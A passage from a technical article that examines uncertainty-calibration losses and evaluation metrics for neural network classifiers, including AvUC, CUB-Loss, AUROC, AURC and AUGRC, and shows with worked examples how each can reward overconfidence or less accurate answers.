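In 2021, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues reported in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* that adding the AvUC loss to ordinary networks, trained without SVI, left them poorly calibrated. This conflicts with Krishnan and Tickoo's result for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, though the two teams used different training set-ups.

Karandikar and colleagues suspected the weights in the soft counts. A model can lower the loss by becoming more confident in its confident errors, as in the example, or less confident in correct but uncertain answers. Reducing the confidence of one of those five answers from 0.6 to 0.51 would cut its weight from 0.352 to 0.306, although the model should be becoming more certain. To test this, they kept the confidence terms in the formula but stopped training from adjusting the network through them. The resulting models were well calibrated.

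Their own version, soft AvUC, removes confidence from the weights altogether. It also replaces the sharp boundary between certain and uncertain with a gradual one. Let h be the entropy divided by its maximum possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1 for any number of classes. The degree of uncertainty is then

t = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)), where z = ln[h(1 − κ) / ((1 − h)κ)].

Here κ is the threshold and T, which is unrelated to temperature scaling, sets how gradual the boundary is. A prediction with h equal to κ counts as half uncertain. With κ = 0.5, an h of 0.6 counts as 0.6 uncertain when T = 1 and as 0.98 uncertain when T = 0.1. Every prediction contributes partly to a certain cell and partly to an uncertain one, so training can move it gradually across the boundary.

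Karandikar and colleagues compared several additional losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Soft AvUC produced the largest reduction in expected calibration error (ECE) across their datasets and main losses, while accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. Its closest competitors included a smoothed form of ECE, which doesn't require classifying predictions as certain or uncertain. On corrupted images, losses that encourage calibration generally beat log loss followed by temperature scaling, but the team's own losses weren't always the best. They didn't compare their methods with ensembles or Bayesian networks.

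They developed a separate procedure, interleaved training, for networks that memorise their training labels. They report that with this procedure, soft losses can still reduce calibration error on new data, even though the network is already perfectly accurate and calibrated on its training data.

### Matching uncertainty to loss

Another approach is to drop the cells. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *CLUE*, compare a model's uncertainty with the size of its loss. For a prediction with loss ℓ and uncertainty u, they minimise

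αℓ + (1 − α)(ℓ − u)²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between making good predictions and matching uncertainty to loss. Because the formula needs only a loss and an uncertainty, it also works for language models and for networks that predict quantities. It has no threshold, and a large mismatch costs more than a small one.

The idea has a sound basis when u is entropy and ℓ is log loss, because the two are equal on average if a model's probabilities are correct. But they can differ widely on a single prediction. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its entropy is 0.33 nats, and its loss is 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. The average of (ℓ − u)² is about 0.43. If the model reported 0.5 instead, its loss and entropy would both always be 0.69, and the squared term would be zero. So the second part of the formula can favour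 underconfidence, and the first part has to prevent it.

Mendes and colleagues report that their method is better calibrated than existing methods, with competitive accuracy. Their comparisons for image classification include an ensemble of five networks but not the AvUC loss, so these comparisons don't show whether matching loss works better than counting cells.

### How far off is a prediction?

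Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, object that AvU counts the predictions in each cell but ignores how far their uncertainty is from the threshold. Two confident errors count the same even if one is just below the threshold and the other is far below it. A model can therefore score well while some of its uncertainties are far too low or too high.

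This is true of AvU. The AvUC loss does vary with distance, because its weights depend on confidence and entropy, but for confident errors it varies in the wrong direction. As the example showed, an error at 0.99 adds less to the loss than an error at 0.9.

Xu and colleagues start from the fact that confidence limits how high or low entropy can be. With three classes and a confidence of 0.6, entropy is lowest if one other class has the remaining 0.4 (0.67 nats) and highest if the other two have 0.2 each (0.95 nats). Their target curve follows the lowest possible entropy when confidence is above a cut-off they set at 0.9, and the highest possible entropy otherwise.

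Their confidence-uncertainty boundary loss, or CUB-Loss, penalises each prediction by its distance from a goal:

| Prediction | Confidence | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Above 0.9 | Lowest possible entropy |
| Accurate | 0.9 or below | Raise confidence to 0.9 |
| Inaccurate | Above 0.9 | Lower confidence to 0.9 |
| Inaccurate | 0.9 or below | Highest possible entropy |

An error at 0.99 is nine times as far from the cut-off as an error at 0.91. The loss rescales each distance to a value d between 0 and 1 and applies a penalty of −ln(1 − d), which grows steeply as d approaches 1. Training adds the sum of these penalties to the usual SVI loss. The new loss fixes the problem with confident errors, but the target curve is a design choice, and nothing in the data shows that it gives the correct uncertainty.

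The main test used chest X-rays from people with COVID-19, other kinds of pneumonia or no findings. The test set had 8,483 images. The last column is the average entropy of wrong answers minus that of right answers.

| Method | Accuracy | AvU | Difference in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVI | 95% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| MC-Dropout | 93% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| SVI with AvUC loss | 84% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| SVI with CUB-Loss | 97% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

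The AvUC loss raised AvU, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, and MC-Dropout did better on all three measures. This is a poor result for AvUC, especially as Krishnan and Tickoo had reported gains with SVI, but it comes from a single random seed. The comparison also includes no calibration error or proper score for AvUC, so it doesn't show which method gave the best probabilities.

The images for each class came from different public collections, so a network might have learned to recognise the collection as well as the disease. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of the source.

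The CUB-Loss was also tested on two other tasks, but only against the same kind of network without it. For grading diabetic eye disease from 3,662 retinal photographs, adding the loss raised accuracy from 80 to 81 per cent and AvU from 0.68 to 0.76. With the training data balanced across grades, the loss left accuracy at 82 per cent but raised AvU from 0.61 to 0.79. With only a quarter of the training data, it raised accuracy from 70 to 76 per cent. For identifying skin lesions, it raised accuracy from 81 to 85 per cent and AvU from 0.79 to 0.84.

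Xu and colleagues also developed a form of temperature scaling with two temperatures, one for predictions that should become more certain and one for those that should become less certain. On the chest X-rays, it reduced the average distance to the target curve from 1.44 to 0.79 per cent. But the expected calibration error rose from 0.56 to 1.00 per cent, so bringing uncertainty closer to the chosen target made the model's confidence a slightly worse guide to its accuracy.

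## Must a calibrated model be certain when right and uncertain when wrong?

A calibrated model must sometimes be wrong when it is certain. At a confidence of 0.9, about one answer in ten should be wrong. At 0.6, which is below most thresholds for certainty, about six in ten should be right.

Asking a model to be uncertain when it is likely to be wrong is therefore different from asking it to be uncertain when it is in fact wrong. Calibration helps with the first, which depends on the answer's probability of being right, but the second depends on the outcome, which the model doesn't have when it answers. Papers often switch between the two requirements. In their abstract, Krishnan and Tickoo ask for high uncertainty when a model is "likely to be inaccurate", but in their introduction they ask for it "when making inaccurate predictions". Xu and colleagues expect a reliable model to be certain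 when its predictions are correct and uncertain when they are incorrect. AvU also depends on the actual outcomes, because its four cells record whether each answer was right.

### The errors of a perfect forecaster

Suppose a forecaster knows that one coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent of the time. Someone tosses each coin 50 times, and the forecaster predicts heads every time, with a confidence of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.6 for the second. Nobody could give better probabilities without seeing the tosses. With an uncertainty threshold of 0.5 nats, the expected results are:

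| | Certain (first coin) | Uncertain (second coin) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong | 5 | 20 |

The forecaster makes 5 confident errors, and 30 of its uncertain answers, more than half, turn out right. It could avoid the confident errors only by seeing the future or by claiming less confidence in the first coin than the evidence supports.

Valdenegro-Toro writes that the confidences of right and wrong answers should ideally be far apart, and attributes any overlap to approximations and distribution shift. The coin forecaster uses no approximations and the coins never change, but the confidences of its right and wrong answers still overlap because the tosses are random.

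The conditional measures that Mukhoti and Gal proposed also depend on how many hard cases there are. In this example, 90 per cent of the certain answers are accurate and 80 per cent of the inaccurate answers are uncertain. If someone tossed the first coin 90 times and the second only 10 times, the certain answers would still be 90 per cent accurate. But there would be 9 confident errors and 4 uncertain ones, so only 31 per cent of the inaccurate answers would be uncertain, even though the forecaster would be just as honest and well informed.

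Mukhoti and Gal reasoned that if a confident model should be accurate, an inaccurate model should be uncertain. This inference holds if confident answers are always right, but it can fail if they are right 90 per cent of the time, because many confident answers can contain more errors than a few uncertain ones.

The same problem arises in research on selective classifiers, which answer only when their confidence is high enough. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares these models with an oracle that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy a that answers a share s of the questions, the oracle's accuracy is 1 when s is at most a, and a/s when s is larger. The coin forecaster has an overall accuracy of 0.75. If it answers only for the first coin, its accuracy is 0.9, while the oracle's is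 1.

That gap of 0.1 comes entirely from what Rabanser and Papernot call Bayes noise, the errors that even the best possible rule would make. For real models, they also attribute parts of the gap to limited capacity, poor ranking, small samples, imperfect training and distribution shift. They tested the effect of noise using artificial data made up of two crescent-shaped groups of points. As they increased the overlap between the groups, the models fell further below the oracle. The same happened on photographs as the human labels became noisier.

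### Calibration and discrimination

The coin forecaster is calibrated and also distinguishes easier tosses from harder ones. A model can have either quality without the other.

A second forecaster can't tell the coins apart but knows that they land heads 75 per cent of the time overall. This forecaster predicts heads with 0.75 confidence on every toss. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Valdenegro-Toro calls constant confidence a degenerate case of calibration and a way to "cheat".

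Suppose another model is also right 75 per cent of the time, but its input contains enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones. It gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98. Its ranking is perfect, but its confidence is useless if taken literally, because the answers at 0.98 are never right.

A formula published by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 separates the two qualities. Put all answers with the same confidence into one group. Let w be a group's share of all answers, p its confidence and a its accuracy, and let ā be the overall accuracy. Within a group, the average Brier score is

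(p − a)² + a(1 − a),

by the same algebra that showed the score to be proper. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w(p − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The first term is miscalibration, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second, which Murphy called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. It is subtracted because more resolution improves the score. The third depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.1875 for all three models.

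| Model | Confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both coins | 0.9 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1650 | 0.70 |
| Constant confidence | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.99 or 0.98 | 0.2402 | 0.1875 | 0.2402 | 1 |

AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Expected calibration error is zero for the first two models if each confidence level has its own bin, so it can't distinguish them. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, not their values, so it ranks the third model first. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it ranks the third model last.

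Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. The third model's past answers would show that it gives 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong, so replacing those numbers with 1 and 0 would reduce its Brier score to zero. But if a model gives 0.75 whichever coin is being tossed, replacing that number with another can't distinguish the coins.

Rabanser and Papernot draw the same conclusion about standard corrections. A correction that preserves the order of the confidences does not change the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers, or of any other most confident share. Some corrections lose information. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the confidences in a bin with one value, which removes the ranking within that bin. With a single bin, the result is the constant-confidence model.

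Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence when there are three or more classes. With T = 2, the confidence of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) falls from 0.60 to 0.46, while that of (0.58, 0.42, 0) falls from 0.58 to 0.54. In practice the effect is small. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently reduced calibration error but left the gap to the oracle almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most.

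They also discuss training a second model to predict the first one's errors, as a better test of whether the first model is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the first model has missed something in the input. A second model that recognised the coins would show that the constant forecaster had missed something. It couldn't improve on the forecaster who knows both coins, because nothing available before a toss predicts the remaining errors.

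### What AvU rewards

AvU gives one point for each answer that is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. If an answer has a chance c of being right, calling it certain earns c points on average and calling it uncertain earns 1 − c. Calling it certain therefore scores higher on average whenever c is above one half.

For the forecaster who knows both coins, honest reports count as certain for the first coin and uncertain for the second. The expected AvU is

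0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

If the forecaster claimed to be certain about both coins, it would be

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

Claiming certainty about the second coin scores higher because that coin lands heads more often than not. The forecaster only has to report a confidence of 0.9 for both coins, which makes the probabilities worse and hides the difference between the coins. At a threshold of 0.6 nats, even the constant-confidence forecaster counts as certain about both coins and scores 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the honest forecaster.

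With two classes, the more probable answer always has at least an even chance of being right. Marking an answer as uncertain therefore never raises the expected AvU of a model that predicts the true probabilities. AvU can exceed accuracy only if most of the uncertain answers are wrong, and in that case switching those answers would make a two-class model more accurate.

In Xu and colleagues' chest X-ray test, the network with the best AvU (0.90) was 97 per cent accurate, so calling every prediction certain would have raised its AvU to 0.97. The other three methods also had an AvU below their accuracy. A doctor would learn nothing from a "certain" label attached to every prediction, so the higher AvU would not have been an improvement.

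With more classes, the best answer can have less than an even chance of being right, and calling it uncertain can then pay. But entropy doesn't reliably identify such answers. Take two predictions in a task with ten classes:

- One gives 0.55 to its answer and 0.05 to each of the other nine classes. Its entropy is 1.68 nats.
- One gives 0.45 to its answer, 0.45 to a second class and 0.10 to a third. Its entropy is 0.95 nats.

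If these probabilities are correct, AvU is highest when the first prediction counts as certain and the second as uncertain. No entropy threshold can classify them this way, because the first prediction has the higher entropy.

As a scoring rule, AvU is improper at any threshold that could count the second coin as uncertain, because a false report scores higher than the true one. If the threshold is so high that every prediction counts as certain, AvU is proper but no longer measures uncertainty.

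### Why a graded score has the same problem

One might hope to fix this by letting the model report a degree of uncertainty s between 0 and 1. In a simple version, a right answer earns 1 − s and a wrong one earns s. The expected score is then

c(1 − s) + (1 − c)s = c + (1 − 2c)s.

The average score is a straight line in s, so the best report is always at one end, s = 0 if c is above one half and s = 1 if c is below it. For the second coin, the honest report s = 0.4 scores 0.52 on average, while s = 0 scores 0.60.

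The lost points equal the absolute difference between s and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This penalty, the absolute error, rewards exaggeration. Squaring the difference would give the Brier score, and honest reporting would again be the best strategy.

The full AvUC loss differs from this simple version in several ways:

- It weights each prediction by confidence as well as by entropy.
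- It combines a whole batch into one ratio, so the effect of one prediction depends on the others. When the soft counts give an agreement of 0.75, removing one unit from the undesirable cells lowers the loss three times as much as adding one unit to the desirable cells.
- It still sorts predictions at a threshold, so a small change in entropy can move a prediction into another cell.
- Training normally adds it to the log loss.

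None of these differences makes honest reporting the strategy with the lowest loss in the coin example. The table gives the average losses over the 100 tosses, with the threshold at 0.5 nats and the AvUC loss multiplied by 3, as in Krishnan and Tickoo's main experiments.

| Confidence reported | Log loss | AvUC loss | Log loss + 3 × AvUC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (true) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.37 |
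| 0.9 for both coins | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 for both coins | 1.16 | 0.003 | 1.17 |

Log loss alone is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, but the combined loss is lower when it reports 0.9 for both coins. Even reporting 0.99 for both gives a lower combined loss than the truth. A smaller weight on AvUC would weaken this incentive but not remove it. Log loss is flat at the true probabilities, so a small change to the report barely raises it, whereas the AvUC loss has a slope there. Even a small weight on AvUC therefore moves the report with the lowest combined loss away from the truth.

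This calculation assumes that the model starts with the true probabilities. Real networks have errors, and a biased term can help if it counteracts one of them. That could explain why Krishnan and Tickoo's Bayesian networks improved on log loss and the Brier score when they added AvUC. But whether the term helps depends on the network and the data, so a developer has to test it each time.

Krishnan and Tickoo also report the expected uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which groups predictions and compares each group's error rate with its average entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The correct forecast has a rescaled entropy of 0.47 and an error rate of 0.10 for the first coin, and 0.97 and 0.40 for the second. The forecaster who knows both coins therefore has a UCE of 0.47, and would have to report about 0.99 for the first coin and 0.92 for the second to reach zero. A lower UCE is therefore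 weak evidence of better calibration, and the improvements in the proper scores are stronger evidence.

### Does zero loss mean perfect calibration?

Krishnan and Tickoo state that the AvUC loss is zero only when a model's uncertainty is perfectly calibrated, which they equate with an AvU of 1. The statement adds nothing if that is their definition of perfect calibration, and it is false if calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, as it does when they measure ECE.

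The model that gives its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98 is a counterexample. The average entropy is 0.056 nats for its right answers and 0.098 for its wrong ones. Krishnan and Tickoo's rule sets the threshold halfway between these averages, at 0.077, so every right answer counts as certain and every wrong one as uncertain. AvU is then 1 and the AvUC loss is zero, even though the answers given a confidence of 0.98 are always wrong.

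A model can even reach zero loss without separating right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer a confidence of 1, the factor 1 − p in the weight of a confident error is zero, so the errors drop out of the formula and the loss is zero for any error rate below 100 per cent. An ordinary network can't output a probability of exactly 1, but it can get very close, as the row for 0.99 in the table suggests.

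Perfect calibration doesn't give zero loss either. The forecaster who knows both coins is perfectly calibrated and has an AvUC loss of 0.29. To get an AvU of 1, a forecaster would have to be certain exactly when the answer turned out right, which is impossible when the outcome is random.

### The debate over propriety

Before publication, one of the four reviewers of Krishnan and Tickoo's paper criticized it for not investigating whether AvUC is a proper loss. The same reviewer asked why AvUC should be better than log loss or the Brier score, and whether the logarithm and the hyperbolic tangent mattered or other functions would work as well. Another reviewer objected that the method had no theoretical justification.

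The meta-reviewer of Krishnan and Tickoo's paper recommended acceptance, citing the method's simplicity and the extensive experiments, but also asked them to put their justification of AvUC as a proper loss in the main text. The published main text includes the claim about zero loss and an appeal to decision theory, but it doesn't prove that true probabilities minimise the expected loss, and the coin example shows that they don't.

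The appeal to decision theory is the better defence. A fourth reviewer had pointed out that training is no longer quite Bayesian inference once AvUC is added to a Bayesian objective, and suggested describing it as loss-calibrated inference. In this approach, the likelihood (here the log loss) makes the model fit the data, and a utility function defines which outcomes matter for the task. The reviewer who had complained about the lack of theory found this satisfactory. On this view AvUC doesn't need to be proper, because it represents the user's preferences, and the likelihood is used to fit the probabilities. The fourth reviewer also noted that training with AvUC alone had failed to converge, so the likelihood is needed.

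This defence makes sense for an approximate model that can't be accurate everywhere, because its errors should fall where they do the least harm. But AvU gives the same weight to a confident error and an unnecessary warning, and few users would agree that these are equally bad, least of all in cancer screening.

Suppose instead that a confident error costs r times as much as an unnecessary warning. A warning is then worthwhile when r(1 − c) is greater than c, or in other words when

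c < r / (1 + r).

AvU corresponds to r = 1 and a cut-off of one half. With r = 4, the cut-off is 0.8. Over the 100 tosses, warning only for the second coin would give a loss of 5 × 4 + 30 = 50, compared with 100 for never warning and 75 for always warning. Warning only for the second coin matches the honest forecaster's pattern of certainty, so the pattern that AvU penalised now gives the smallest loss of the three.

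Changing r doesn't require retraining the model or altering its probabilities. Two clinics could use the same calibrated forecasts, but one that set r at 4 would ask for a second opinion on answers with a confidence of 0.6, and one that set it at 1.2 would not.

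## Can a model raise its score by answering worse?

A model can raise its AvU by claiming too much certainty, but it can also do so by giving wrong answers. AvU counts an uncertain answer as a success if it is wrong and as a failure if it is right. Suppose a useful model gives these results on 100 cases:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85 | 5 |
| Inaccurate | 4 | 6 |

Suppose a model answers 100 cases and gets 90 right. It is certain about 85 of the right answers and uncertain about the other five. Of its ten wrong answers, it is certain about four and uncertain about six. Accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU) is the share of answers that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, so the model's AvU is (85 + 6) / 100 = 0.91. If it had got the five uncertain right answers wrong and still been uncertain about them, its accuracy would have fallen to 85 per cent and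 its AvU would have risen to 0.96. A model that gets all 100 cases wrong and is uncertain about all of them has an AvU of 1.00, the highest possible.

The AvUC loss has the same flaw. The always-wrong model has no predictions in either undesirable cell, so its loss is −ln 1 = 0.

Getting every answer wrong requires some information about the right answers, since random guesses are sometimes right. But random guessing can come close. If a model picks one of K classes at random and gives them all almost equal probabilities, every answer counts as uncertain and its expected AvU is 1 − 1/K. That is 0.90 with ten classes and 0.999 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With 12 or more classes, random guessing has a higher AvU than the useful model.

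### Why AvUC needs another loss beside it

Krishnan and Tickoo add AvUC to the usual training loss. To see what the usual loss contributes, suppose the task has ten classes and the useful model has a confidence of 0.95 when it is certain and 0.5 when it is uncertain. The model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, and the uncertainty threshold is 1 nat.

| Model | Accuracy | AvU | AvUC loss | Log loss | Log loss + 3 × AvUC loss |
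|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 90% | 0.91 | 0.041 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Random guesses | 10% | 0.90 | 0.012 | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| Always wrong and unsure | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The useful model has the worst AvUC loss of the three. Adding the log loss makes it the best by a wide margin, because log loss depends on the probability of the true class, which is only about 0.1 for the other two models. In this example, the always-wrong model would beat the useful one only if the weight on AvUC were above about 45, instead of 3.

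The log loss also counteracts a smaller incentive to answer worse. Karandikar and colleagues noticed that a model can lower the AvUC loss by becoming less confident in an answer that is right but uncertain. If its confidence falls far enough, another class overtakes the right one, and the prediction becomes wrong and uncertain, a combination AvUC rewards.

A large enough bonus for accuracy could serve the same purpose as the log loss. Suppose a model earns one point for each answer that counts towards AvU, plus w points for each right answer. An uncertain answer then earns w if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the model gains from getting its uncertain answers right only if w is above 1.

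Later studies have also combined AvUC with another loss. For example, *Uncertainty Aware Training to Improve Deep Learning Model Calibration* (2023), a study of heart scans, adds AvUC to its baseline loss with an adjustable weight.

There is little evidence about what happens without a second loss. A reviewer of Krishnan and Tickoo's paper noted a failed attempt to train on AvUC alone, but this doesn't prove that the network was gaming the loss. A network that had found the always-wrong solution would have converged, with a loss of zero. The ratio in the formula might be unstable, or the threshold might have been poor, since setting it normally takes some training with the ordinary loss.

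### Averaging over thresholds

Averaging AvU over many thresholds, as Krishnan and Tickoo also tried, would stop a model from exploiting a single threshold, but a model could still score well by being wrong and unsure. An always-wrong model with nearly maximal entropy counts as uncertain at almost every threshold, so its average AvU is still about 1.00.

The useful model does worse than before. In the ten-class example, its entropy is 0.31 nats when it is certain and 1.79 when it is uncertain, and the maximum possible is 2.30. At thresholds below 0.31, all its answers count as uncertain, and its AvU is 0.10. Its AvU averaged evenly over all thresholds from zero to the maximum is 0.80, compared with 0.90 for random guessing.

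The problem is the cell that rewards wrong answers, so a better measure would have to leave it out. One option is to compare the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones.

### AUROC and its critics

The AUC used earlier, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), makes this comparison one pair of answers at a time. It needs no threshold, and it is undefined for a model that is always wrong, so a model can no longer raise its score by getting every answer wrong.

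A model can raise its AUROC by answering worse. Suppose it gives ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, and those at ranks 4 and 9 are wrong, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. There are 8 × 2 = 16 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Three right answers rank above the first error and seven above the second, so the right answer ranks higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.625.

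Now suppose the answers at ranks 7, 8 and 10 are wrong too, with the same confidence as before. There are 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Three right answers rank above the error at rank 4, and all five rank above each of the other four errors, so the AUROC is 23/25 = 0.92. Accuracy has fallen to 50 per cent, but the AUROC has risen because the three answers that changed from right to wrong had low confidence and had each ranked below at least one error.

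Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, made this criticism using a real image classifier that was 95.3 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. They imagined a copy that got 300 of the classifier's least confident right answers wrong. Accuracy fell to 92.3 per cent, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. They concluded that AUROC is fair only for comparing methods that score the same set of predictions, and that using it more widely encourages developers to sacrifice accuracy.

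*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) defends AUROC with two arguments and a large set of measurements. The first argument is that the copy is artificial, because a real model that changed its answer would normally change its confidence too. This is a fair reason to think the problem is unlikely to arise by accident.

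Their second argument is that a higher AUROC can reflect a real improvement. If enough right answers become wrong, every remaining right answer will rank above every error, and a user can accept the top answers without risk. But the user could already safely accept the same answers from the original model. In the example, the top three answers are right and the fourth is wrong both before and after the change. The changed model never makes fewer errors than the original, however many of the top answers a user accepts.

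The argument works better for two unrelated models. Galil and colleagues imagine a model that predicts share prices with 95 per cent accuracy and always reports a confidence of 0.95. A second model is right only 40 per cent of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who can skip trades could avoid every mistake by trading only when the second model reports 0.6, so its AUROC is 1, compared with 0.5 for the first. The first model is far better for someone who has to act on every prediction, and Galil and colleagues accept that AUROC is meaningless when a model can't abstain.

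Their measurements cover 523 ImageNet classifiers. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. So there is no general tendency for inaccurate models to have a high AUROC, but AUROC is also almost useless for predicting accuracy across the whole set. The overall figure combines strong correlations in opposite directions. The correlation was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNetV2 models, so someone choosing an EfficientNetV2 model by AUROC alone would tend to pick a less accurate one. The measurements also don't show what would happen if developers trained directly for AUROC, which is the danger that Ding and colleagues describe.

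### Risk and coverage

Ding and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which depends on how many errors a model makes as well as how its confidence ranks them. Suppose a model answers only its most confident cases and leaves the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It was 0.438 per cent for the classifier and 0.605 per cent for the worsened copy, correctly identifying the copy as worse.

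AURC has its own critics. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that it can improve even when a model has become both less accurate and worse at ranking its answers. The reason is that a confident error counts at nearly every level of coverage, and counts most when the model answers few cases. Among n answers, an error at rank r adds

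(1/n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the average. With ten answers, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and one at rank 4 adds 0.110.

Traub and colleagues propose using generalised risk instead, which is the share of all cases that the model both answers and gets wrong. If a model answers 20 of 100 cases and makes 2 errors, its selective risk is 0.10 and its generalised risk is 0.02. The area under this curve, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

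AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)².

A lower score is again better. An error at rank 1 now adds 0.095 and one at rank 4 adds 0.065, so the most confident error no longer dominates the score. The table applies all these measures to ten answers. The first two rows repeat the earlier example, and the last two show the flaw in AURC.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
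|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.13 | 0.080 |
| 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.145 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.165 |

From the third row to the fourth, accuracy and AUROC both get worse, but AURC improves because the error at rank 1 is gone. AUGRC gets worse, as it should, since by its formula it can improve only if accuracy or AUROC does.

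The flaw also affects real comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC gave a better score to one method than to another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its answers. The difference came from a few very confident errors, mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Among 13 ways of scoring confidence, the best three under AURC differed from the best three under AUGRC on five of six datasets.

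*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) supports the criticism. Zhou and colleagues write AURC as an average loss in which each answer has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than that answer's. The weight is 0.69 for an answer in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit. They think the order of the most confident answers usually means little, so they propose a training loss that ignores the ranking among them.

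AUGRC is the best of these measures for comparing methods in general, but it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that reports 0.99 for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones therefore gets the best AUGRC possible at its accuracy. AUGRC also averages over levels of coverage that a user may never choose. The two share-price models have AUGRCs of 0.025 and 0.18, but a reader can't tell from these figures that the second model can answer 40 per cent of cases without error.

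Galil and colleagues found a similar case among real models. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but it couldn't reach 95 per cent accuracy at any coverage. The transformer could at every coverage below 50 per cent. If users know what accuracy they need, it makes more sense to measure how many cases a model can answer at that accuracy. At a required accuracy of 80 per cent, the model in the first row of the table can answer all ten cases and the one in the second row only six. This measure covers only one requirement, so it is a poor guide if the requirement later changes.

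### Feigned doubt

All these measures assume that the model's confidence reflects what it has learned. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) considers a model owner who deliberately lowers that confidence. In its example, a lender wants to turn away a group of applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender alters its model to report low confidence for that group, then sends those applicants through a slow, demanding review that many will abandon. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender can say it was being cautious.

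The owner benefits here from the refusals, not from a higher score. AvU would fall slightly, because right answers that used to be certain would count as uncertain. But the model still gives the same answers, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the change. In one experiment, the targeted group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2 per cent of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7 per cent before the change and 91.8 per cent after it.

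Calibration can expose the change, because the model is now right much more often than its confidence suggests. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that works as follows:

1. The owner commits to one version of the model, so it can't switch to another during the audit.
2. An auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The owner calculates the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, as for the expected calibration error.
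4. The model fails if the gap in any bin is larger than the auditor allows.

The owner also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data behind it. The auditor can then be sure the confidences came from the committed model, and the owner doesn't have to disclose how the model works.

Checking each bin is important because an average can hide a large gap in a small group. In the lending experiment, the expected calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the gap in the affected bin was 0.114.

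A single bin can mix artificially lowered confidence scores with genuine ones. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.6 for 100 applicants. For 20 of them, in a targeted group, the score has been lowered, and the model is right about 19. For the other 80 the score is genuine, and the model is right about 48. The bin's overall accuracy is 67 per cent, only 0.07 above the reported confidence, but the gap for the targeted group is 0.35. If 0.6 were the true chance of being right, 19 or more right answers out of 20 would occur in only about one sample in 1,900. An auditor who suspects a particular group should therefore test it separately.

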